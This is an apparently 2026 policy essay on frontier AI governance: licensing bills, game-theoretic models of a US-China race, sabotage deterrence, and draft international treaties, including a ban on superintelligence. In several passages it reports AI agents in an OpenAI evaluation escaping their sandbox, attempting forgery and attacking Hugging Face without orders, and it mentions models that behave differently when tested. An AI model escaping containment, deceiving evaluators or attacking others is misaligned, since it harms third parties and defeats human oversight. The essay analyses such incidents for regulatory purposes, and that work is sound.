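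The November elections strengthened the political case for a federal floor. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast reports that Ted Lieu, the Kill Switch Act's Democratic sponsor and an incoming party leader, would reject any bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto by Trump, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House if every member voted. None of the three speakers at the December debate was confident of a comprehensive law within a year. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) follows 11 bills that have bipartisan support and cover less disputed subjects, but even these had not reached a vote of the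 full House by mid-September.

### The argument for licensing

Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must show that a model is safe enough before it can go ahead. An emergency power instead lets a model go ahead until an official shows that it is dangerous.

Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues made an early version of the argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They start from the premise that a model can develop dangerous abilities that nobody predicted. Events in 2026 mostly support this. OpenAI's tests detected Astra's hacking ability before release, but the company did not foresee that its agents would organise an attack on another firm.

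The next premise is that harm is hard to prevent once a model is released, because users find ways around safeguards and the weights can spread through publication or theft. This is less true of a closed model, which the developer can withdraw.

The argument also assumes that developers will not restrain themselves enough voluntarily. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation was unlikely to be sufficient, and the competitive pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic since then gives little reason to disagree.

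Together these premises support an outside check before release, but not necessarily licensing. Under the EU's approach, for example, a provider needs no permission but must assess its model and answer to a regulator that can withdraw it. To prefer licensing, one must also believe that waiting usually does less harm than a mistake. Suppose a review delays $1 billion of benefits and the possible accident would cost $100 billion. The review is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than one percentage point. That depends on whether the regulator can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, which is the least certain premise. Anderljung and colleagues were tentative about licensing, which they treated as one possible way to enforce the safety standards and reporting duties they recommended with more confidence.

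Regulators lack knowledge. The FRONTIER Act would give most of its duties to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have 180 days to write the main rules. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill creates this post in a single line, with no budget and no special power to hire experts. The June draft had authorised $100 million a year for the existing federal AI testing centre and let it pay specialists above the normal government scale. More funding would fix part of the problem. A regulator can also require developers to prove that their systems are safe, as drug regulators do when they require clinical trials.

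A drug trial measures whether patients get better, but nobody has an equivalent test for a model that might behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A regulator that demanded proof of safety would have to either refuse every advanced model or approve models on the basis of paperwork. A more workable licence would depend on conditions that an inspector can check, such as whether monitoring is switched on and whether the weights are secure. It would make known precautions compulsory, though it would not certify that the model is safe.

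Licensing may also protect incumbents. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. A high threshold avoids most of this problem, because a laboratory that can afford a frontier training run can afford to comply. The objection is stronger against broad schemes such as the National AI Charter Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the outline does not define "AI company". AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need approval from Congress, renewed every ten years. This would favor companies with good lobbyists, and a majority party could use its vote to reward friends.

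Others warn that licensing would drive developers abroad, but that depends on what the licence covers. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a model in Europe, so a company gains nothing by moving its laboratory unless it also gives up European customers. A licence for training is easier to escape, since a company could rent computers in another country. Neither kind covers a foreign laboratory that never sells in the licensing country. China requires a check before release, which weakens the claim that only the West would accept such a burden, but doesn't address the worry about private development there.

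### A model that never leaves its developer

The July attack on Hugging Face is a hard test for all these laws, because it began inside OpenAI and mainly involved an unreleased model.

A licence for release would have made no difference, because OpenAI had not yet asked to release anything. A licence for training would have come early enough, but a regulator judging only the model could easily have missed the danger, which came partly from a poorly contained and poorly monitored evaluation. The training licence would have helped only if it had required monitoring of every run in which a model could use tools. If OpenAI is right about its public safeguards, that requirement might well have been enough. It would be easier to impose through a licence for the company than through a licence for each model. Jayapal's outline requires approval of high-risk systems only before release, but it would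 also make executives certify safety every quarter under penalty of perjury and let federal inspectors trigger a shutdown directly.

Existing laws cover the incident less well. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so its duty to report serious incidents probably did not apply. SB 53 counts loss of control as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, and nobody was killed or injured. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. The agents' attempts at forgery might qualify, but only if they also showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

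The Kill Switch Act excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. The bill lets Homeland Security revise which companies and technologies it covers, so officials might be able to add unreleased models, but they could not remove the exclusion for testing. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would have prevented the attack if its pause had been in force before OpenAI trained the model, but it would also have stopped all other training on that scale.

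The FRONTIER Act handles the case best, because its summary lists loss of control as a reportable incident without requiring an injury, and its emergency orders extend to internal use. To issue one, however, the Secretary would have had to show an imminent risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, far more than the attack caused. Timing is a larger problem, because OpenAI identified its own agents only after the attack was over and so could not have reported them while an order might still have stopped them.

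## When states would agree to limits

National law cannot reach every foreign laboratory, so a government may fear that restricting its own companies would only help another state get ahead. Whether it would accept limits anyway depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the race is and what it expects its rival to do.

### A race between two states

A small game with illustrative numbers shows how those two beliefs interact. Two states each choose either to race towards much more powerful AI or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60, the value of slower and safer progress. If only one races, it wins 100 and the other gets 0, but with probability q there is a catastrophe in which each loses 400. If both race, the same catastrophe has probability p, and otherwise each has an even chance of winning the 100. Presumably p is higher than q, because two racers cut more corners than one.

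If only one state races, its expected payoff is 100(1 − q) − 400q, or 100 − 500q. The other state's expected payoff is −400q, since it suffers the catastrophe too. If both race, each has an expected payoff of 50(1 − p) − 400p, or 50 − 450p.

| Beliefs about risk | Race alone | Hold back while the other races | Both race | Both hold back | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.05, p = 0.10 | 75 | −20 | 5 | 60 | Race, whatever the other does |
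| q = 0.10, p = 0.15 | 50 | −40 | −17.5 | 60 | Do what the other does |
| q = 0.10, p = 0.25 | 50 | −40 | −62.5 | 60 | Hold back, whatever the other does |

With the lowest risks, racing gets a state 75 instead of 60 if its rival holds back, and 5 instead of −20 if its rival races. So both race and get 5 each, although both would prefer the 60 they would get by holding back. Promises do not solve this prisoner's dilemma, because each state gains by breaking its word. Verification can solve it if cheating is exposed early enough for the other state to join the race, since the cheat then gets 5 instead of 75. If the chance of exposure is d, cheating yields 75 − 70d on average, which drops below 60 once d passes about 21%. Inspectors would not have to catch every violation, but they would have to expose cheating while the other state could still catch up.

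With q at 10% and p at 15%, neither state gains by cheating on a rival that holds back, since holding back is worth 60 and racing 50. But if the rival races, racing is better (−17.5 against −40), so two states that would both rather stop may race anyway because each fears that the other will. A state should hold back only if it is more than about 69% sure that its rival will too. The obstacle is trust, so inspections and anything else that makes intentions easier to read will help, and nobody has to threaten a penalty.

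When p reaches 25%, a state does better to stay out even while its rival races, and it needs neither trust nor verification.

The prizes are the same in all three cases, and only the beliefs about risk differ. Fairly small changes in those beliefs turn a problem of cheating into a problem of trust, and then into no problem. The two states may also disagree. If one accepts the lowest estimates of the risk and the other accepts the highest, only the first races. Something like this happened with biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for other countries. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention, which provided for no inspections, and then secretly built a huge programme.

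Unlike the players in this game, real states can slow down partly and change course as they watch each other, and there are more than two of them. They may also regard a rival's victory as much worse than 0. Suppose a state values losing the race at −100. Even with p at 25%, it now expects −130 if it holds back against a racer and −100 if it races too. Racing is then the better response to a racer, so fear of a rival's victory brings back the problem of trust.

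### How much caution a lead buys

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a model around this fear in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Every team in the model has to race, but each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Teams also differ in skill. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build safe AI as to build it itself, and at 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than disaster.

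When two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, where e is the enmity between the teams. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity (e = 1), the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

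Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. Two teams that know they are about equally capable will give up nearly all caution for a small advantage. In the two-state game, by contrast, information about risk can help if it convinces an optimist that the race is dangerous. In practice, it is hard to share one kind of information without the other. When OpenAI reported that Astra could break out of a well-defended browser, it gave other governments a reason to worry about such models and a measure of how far ahead the company was.

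Their model doesn't include an option to stop racing, so it can show what makes a race less reckless but not when states would end it.

### Keep a lead and slow down later

The Δ/e result is the best theoretical support for a strategy popular in Washington, which is to get well ahead first and then use part of the lead for safety work when the dangerous stage arrives. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, has argued all year for getting well ahead. In May, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he doubted there would be any discussions with China if China were leading, and said the United States would write its own practices and values into the rules and then roll them out to the world. A month later he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest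 risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

The two-state game partly supports him. Suppose the stronger state would win nine races out of ten. With q at 10% and p at 15%, the weaker state expects −51.5 from racing and −40 from staying out, so it stays out. The stronger state then doesn't need to trust its rival to hold back, and it prefers the 60 from mutual restraint to the 50 from racing alone, so it holds back too. With q at 5% and p at 10%, the weaker state also stays out, but the stronger one races alone for 75. A lead therefore produces restraint only if the leader thinks racing alone is dangerous enough, which in this game means putting q above 8%.

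The present American government shows little sign of thinking so. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, President Trump said that AI had "some bad elements" but called it "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Supporters of the strategy can reply that a later president might disagree and would want the lead, which nobody can recover once it is lost. That is a fair point, but a lead also shrinks during the wait, because rivals can copy published methods, distil models or steal weights. A state that expects to lose permanently also has a reason to take more risks or to attack the leader's project.

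### Threaten sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival gain decisive superiority. The sabotage would begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and could go as far as physical strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each state would hesitate to seek such superiority. The three writers call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it already describes the world to some extent, because AI projects are easy to damage. They want governments to make the standoff more stable, for example by agreeing on how sabotage would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

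The threat of sabotage could deter a state from racing even if sabotage often failed. A state that expects 75 from racing alone will prefer the 60 from mutual restraint once it sees more than a 20% chance that sabotage will leave it with nothing. But the threat has to be believable. Even if sabotage were certain to succeed and restore the 60, the state making the threat would gain 55 from it, because it could expect 5 from joining the race instead. So it should strike only if it expects to lose less than 55 in the resulting fight. It could easily lose more than that in a war between nuclear powers.

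Nobody can say in advance which training run would be decisive, and a rival's spies may not see progress in algorithms, which happens on private computers, so a state could strike too early or too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that nuclear deterrence has survived a good deal of ambiguity, and that covert sabotage does not always lead to war. The computer worm Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, wrecked centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme without starting a war. But Iran was much weaker than the states widely believed to be behind the attack, and China is not in that position.

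Unlike missiles, AI agents can attack without orders, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face in 2026. If they had hit a Chinese laboratory, Beijing could have mistaken the attack for American sabotage and retaliated. Deterrence depends on knowing who attacked and on whose orders, and in July even OpenAI took a week to work that out.

Even successful deterrence stops only the other side and does not help a state control its own systems, a problem that now concerns Wang. As Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote on 22 November that he found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people, VOA reports.

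### Agree on limits

An agreement can address loss of control in every participating country, because all of them slow down. It need not be a ban and could instead pace development, which means going more slowly at the most advanced level so that safety work can keep up. This idea appeared in a July 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, and in Amodei's essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Amodei proposed starting with independent evaluators inside the laboratories, then coordinating the speed of progress between companies, and finally cooperating between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

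That order makes sense given the incentives in the game. A company can let evaluators in before its rivals do, because it gives up little and becomes easier to trust. A company that slows down loses ground unless its rivals slow down too, and the same is true of countries. If only American laboratories slowed down, China would catch up, which is why people who want the United States to keep its lead object to pacing. Their objection applies to a purely American slowdown, but not to one that includes China.

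Two other objections apply even then. One is that states might cheat, although the 21% figure suggests that a fairly modest chance of timely detection could be enough. The other is that only the state in front wants to freeze the ranking, so it might have to offer the state behind something in return for an agreement, perhaps a share of the benefits of AI.

If both governments believe the risks are low, a bad accident that falls short of catastrophe is most likely to change their minds. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had this effect. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline the following June, and by August they had signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each could detect most such explosions from outside the other's territory, a large advantage that limits on AI training would lack because training runs produce no fallout.

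### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not announced any limit on training or releasing models.

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue under the new arrangement in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meaning AI in general, while China calls them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. Some have compared the incident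 channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify a call or what each side would have to disclose.

Someone on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been too short in September and that the specifics would have to wait for the November dialogue on AI. The account's article in 华尔街见闻, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggests that China and the United States should first settle what counts as a major risk, then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report. A shared definition of major risk would be useful because an agreement is so sensitive to disagreement about p and q.

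Bessent was cautious about the US-China dialogue on AI in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, but said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

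Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that both countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the official account quoted by Global Times (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its statement on the meeting, but neither side announced a breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports. In his speech to the APEC summit, Trump vowed to block any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations. The two statements are compatible if he meant that each country should write its own rules, but that would leave little room for a treaty.

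The most specific result of the talks became public a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks contains this. The Chinese foreign ministry's account refers to human control but mentions no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes. It is also unclear whether an officer would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. If Bessent described the new understanding accurately, it extends one from November 2024, when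 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent said this understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which may explain why it was possible. Neither government wants a machine to start a war on its behalf, so each has a reason to keep to the rule whatever the other does. A government that thinks it can win the race safely would not have the same reason to keep to a limit on training. In the same interview, Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

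| Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Regular dialogue on AI risks and benefits | Agreed in September and announced by both governments |
| Channel for reporting AI incidents | Agreed in September; no public rules on what to report or when |
| A human role in major military actions | Agreed according to Bessent; not in any published text |
| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Expected by Bessent; no agreement announced |
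| Common definition of a major risk | Suggested in Chinese commentary as a topic for talks |
| Limits on training or releasing models | No agreement announced |

聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported beforehand that both sides had confirmed 27 November for the follow-up meeting, but in early December it was still unconfirmed whether they had met and what came of it. Three days before the planned date, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the dialogue from warning about accidents to preventing them.

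Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The topics include AI regulation, trade and Taiwan, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026). Britain then takes over the G20 presidency. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to unite rich countries behind common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. He will probably start with private talks and make no substantial move in Miami. One senior figure familiar with the discussions compared the plan to a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition could agree on standards for its own markets, but without the United States and China, those standards would not cover the two countries whose race it most needs to slow.

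## What an international treaty could contain

If the United States and China ever move from talks to an agreement, they will have to decide how binding it should be and who may check that they comply.

### From declarations to agencies

A declaration states shared intentions but is not binding. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below thresholds they had set, but no court or agency enforces these promises.

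A framework convention is a legally binding treaty in which members accept general principles, agree to keep meeting, and leave hard limits to later negotiations. Those limits can follow quickly, as they did after states signed a convention on the ozone layer in 1985 and agreed two years later to cut the chemicals that damage it. On climate change, states have argued about cuts since 1992. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in 2024, is a framework convention. It requires members to make sure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't limit what AI anyone may train. Members can choose how to deal with private companies and can exempt national security.

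A treaty with binding limits forbids something specific. In 1974, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, but no such treaty exists for AI.

An agency with its own powers employs inspectors who can check sites in person. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, whose inspectors work inside nuclear facilities and whose board can report a state to the UN Security Council. The inspectors have only the rights that a country's government has accepted by treaty, and they can't force their way in.

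The UN's bodies on AI are much weaker. Its scientific panel released a first global assessment in July 2026, and its dialogue on AI governance gives governments a place to talk, but neither can make rules. In *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, Accascina (2026) complains that the UN has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Britain and the United States test frontier models through voluntary agreements with developers, and he asks why the other 191 states should not have the same assurance. In late November, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

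### A ban on stronger models

The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in November 2025 would set binding limits and create an agency. Members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the text defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a system for that ability, so under the draft, anyone who breaks the training limits is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

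The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council and might remain the only ones. The council would decide by consensus and oversee a technical body that runs the treaty from day to day. The head of that body could change a training limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The draft forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP and sets conditions for those between 10^22 and 10^24. A developer would have to submit its code, let officials examine its data under supervision, and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could examine the model partway through and order a pause. It could also make exceptions, for example for medical technology and self-driving cars.

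Governments would have 120 days to gather every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared facilities open to inspection. Sixteen of these AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and secretly training a model on them would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and the council could cap the number made each year.

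A limit on computation becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so the draft restricts research too. Governments would ban or supervise work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would do the same for work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that avoid monitored facilities. Research on particular applications would stay legal. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of.

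These research limits are the hardest part of the draft to enforce. People can think of a better algorithm without a laboratory, and an American ban on publishing one might violate the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

The draft is also becoming outdated. It lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that they could help much in creating superintelligence. But METR has since concluded that Anthropic's models are probably improving faster. If AI does much of the work behind this acceleration, a treaty would also have to control how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive.

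**Enforcement.** If one member accused another of cheating, the accused government would have five days to explain itself. The council could then impose more monitoring, make the government give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project or bomb the data centre. It would not need permission, but it would have to justify the attack publicly, and the council would review it. Other members would promise not to retaliate against an attack that met the treaty's conditions.

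The United States and China are the states most able to build superintelligence, and under this draft each could block short-notice inspections of its own sites, because the council must approve every such inspection by consensus. They could still spy on each other, which the draft encourages. A sister draft from If Anyone Builds It, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, removes this veto by having a council of 15 countries approve inspections by majority vote. But the United States and China would be less likely to join a treaty that let eight other governments send inspectors into their data centres.

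The treaty would have no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have shown, over years, that they can keep AI under control, and think this could take decades. A state could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, members could still attack the project.

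**Staged adoption.** Scher and colleagues do not expect states to accept all this at once, so they sketch a possible path:

1. The two powers promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and they begin tracking chips.
2. They set up secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential information each year and announce large training runs in advance.
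3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. They put the full treaty into force, and other countries join.
5. Researchers use the time to work out how to build superintelligence safely.
6. The world builds it.

The United States and China announced an incident channel in September 2026 that resembles part of the second stage. They have not announced the first stage's promise about cyberattacks.

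Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead, imposing costs on industry and financial markets, risking leaks of secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian abuse. They also write that "there is not yet political will to implement this agreement," but MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft says that political will often appears suddenly, for example after a crisis or a near miss.

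### Audits or an agency instead of a ban

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would let companies train models of any size, as long as those above a compute threshold pass audits. Auditors would examine the model and the company's information security and management, and a network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. An earlier draft treaty, in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would regulate models above 10^21 FLOP, with audits as one possible requirement, and ban those above 10^24. The ban would cover possessing and using the larger models as well as training them, so it would have outlawed GPT-4.

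An audit treaty works only if auditors can recognise a dangerous model. The case for national licensing also rests on this assumption, which is its least certain. Scher and colleagues reject such plans because they believe no regulator or international standards body knows how to make very advanced AI safe.

The other option is an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sam Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA" for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a proposal for the UN to convene one, with the United States and China negotiating the first version by 2028.

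*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) sets out the fullest plan. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an international agency would set common safeguards, certify the national regulatory systems and eventually inspect data centres. The agency would also help members share in the benefits of AI. A second agreement would press countries to get their systems certified by barring those without certification from importing advanced chips.

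That pressure would be strong on most countries but weak on the United States and China, the two that matter most. American companies design most of the chips, so the United States would have little reason to fear losing access to them. China already faces American restrictions on advanced chips and is building its own supply chain. An offer to lift the restrictions might persuade China to join, but the offer would become less attractive as Chinese chips improved.

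| | Ban (Scher and colleagues) | Audits (*International Agreements on AI Safety*) | Agency (Belfield) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unapproved training above 10^22, and some research | Developing a model above a threshold without the required audits | Exporting advanced chips to a country without certified regulation |
| Who decides | The United States and China, by consensus | A network of national AI safety institutes | The agency certifies countries, which regulate their own companies |
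| What happens to a violator | Sanctions, loss of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack | A pause, which the developer's government would have to enforce | The country loses access to imported chips |
| How it ends or loosens | No end date; the council can change the limits; a state that leaves gives up its large chip clusters | Development resumes once the risk is acceptable | The compute threshold rises over time; a state that leaves loses chip imports |

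### What arms control suggests

**The Non-Proliferation Treaty.** President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 or 20 states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Nine have them today, and the treaty is probably part of the reason there are so few. India, Pakistan and Israel built theirs without joining, and North Korea tested a bomb three years after leaving and has kept its weapons despite UN sanctions. The world has survived these failures, but Scher and colleagues compare a single superintelligence to a mass nuclear war, so by their reasoning an AI treaty would have to prevent every such failure.

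Belfield points out that AI chips are in one way easier to control than nuclear goods. Many steps in making the chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of controlled nuclear equipment has six to 59 manufacturers.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a poor model for AI in terms of whom it restricts. It let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and they accept only voluntary IAEA inspections. An AI treaty that copied it would require inspections everywhere except in the countries with the leading laboratories. AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons for other reasons. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, reporting on a Foreign Affairs analysis, notes that people can copy and adapt models, that private companies build them, and that no AI disaster comparable to Hiroshima has made the danger undeniable.

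Treaties in which the strongest states limited themselves are a closer match for an AI treaty. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to scrap warships that the text listed by name. The treaty worked for over a decade, until Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave.

The **Chemical Weapons Convention**, in force since 1997, is the most encouraging precedent. It has 193 parties, and by 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. Members can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Scher and colleagues modelled their proposed inspections on this mechanism but reversed the voting rule, so that one objection is enough to stop an inspection.

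Even the stronger rule went unused in the convention's first 25 years, as no member demanded such an inspection. Enforcement against Syria was also weak. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up some 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces went on using chemical weapons. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and the convention's other members suspended Syria's right to vote in 2021. A powerful country, or one with a powerful ally, might expect equally mild treatment under an AI treaty.

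Major powers could give up nerve gas without losing much because it was of little military use to them and nobody sold it to consumers, but a ban on stronger AI would take away the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and the secret Soviet programme shows how easily a state could break it. An attempt to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the text. Most states besides the Soviet Union seem to have obeyed the treaty anyway, probably because germs make poor weapons for an army that has to operate near them. A state might gain far more by secretly training a stronger AI, so states would probably break an AI treaty without inspections more often.

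Frontier AI training is currently easier to inspect than biological research because it requires a data centre, which is much larger than the few rooms a germ laboratory needs. That advantage will shrink if algorithms keep improving.

For over a decade, governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. The latest conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a binding commitment. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations on rules, and U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. The talks take place under a convention that 128 countries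 have ratified, and any one of them can block a decision.

Supporters of a treaty can avoid that veto by negotiating elsewhere. In 1997 a group of willing states agreed to ban anti-personnel landmines this way, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 five European states that feared Russia announced that they were leaving the treaty. Negotiating elsewhere can produce a treaty, but it may not bind the states with the most to give up.

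The analogy with autonomous weapons is weakest on incentives. When such a weapon goes wrong, the victims are mostly enemies and bystanders, so its owner has little reason to give it up. An AI that escapes control endangers its owner too. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* stresses this point, arguing that superintelligent systems would pursue their own objectives rather than serve as anyone's tools. Governments that believed this would have a selfish reason to accept a ban, but any that expected to keep control would treat AI like any other weapon.

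### The case against a ban

**Lost benefits.** The MIRI draft would deprive people of whatever stronger general models might discover. About 60 million people die each year. If better AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, a 20-year ban would result in about 12 million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the ban would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.15 percentage points.

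Scher and colleagues report that many experts put that chance at around 10%. Anyone who accepts this figure needs only modest confidence in the treaty to support it. If the chance is 0.1%, a ban would not be worthwhile even if it removed the whole risk. The calculation leaves out the interests of future generations, which would favour a ban, and the danger that enforcing the ban starts a war, which would count against it.

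The MIRI draft would give the United States and China power over AI development in other countries. A university in Brazil, for example, would need permission from both Washington and Beijing to train a medium-sized general model. The technical body would also have to pass all its information to both governments unfiltered. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that the two countries already lead in AI, that a small council can act fast and that it could admit more members. They also argue that the present race is worse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built.

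That comparison is fair if the race would end in superintelligence, but it doesn't explain why two governments need so much power over everyone else. The sister draft gives every member a vote on overall policy and keeps details of lawful training runs confidential. A compromise might give the United States and China a veto over changes to the treaty's limits, while other members share control of inspections and ordinary approvals.

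**Countries outside the treaty.** A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined, so a partial ban may only delay AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

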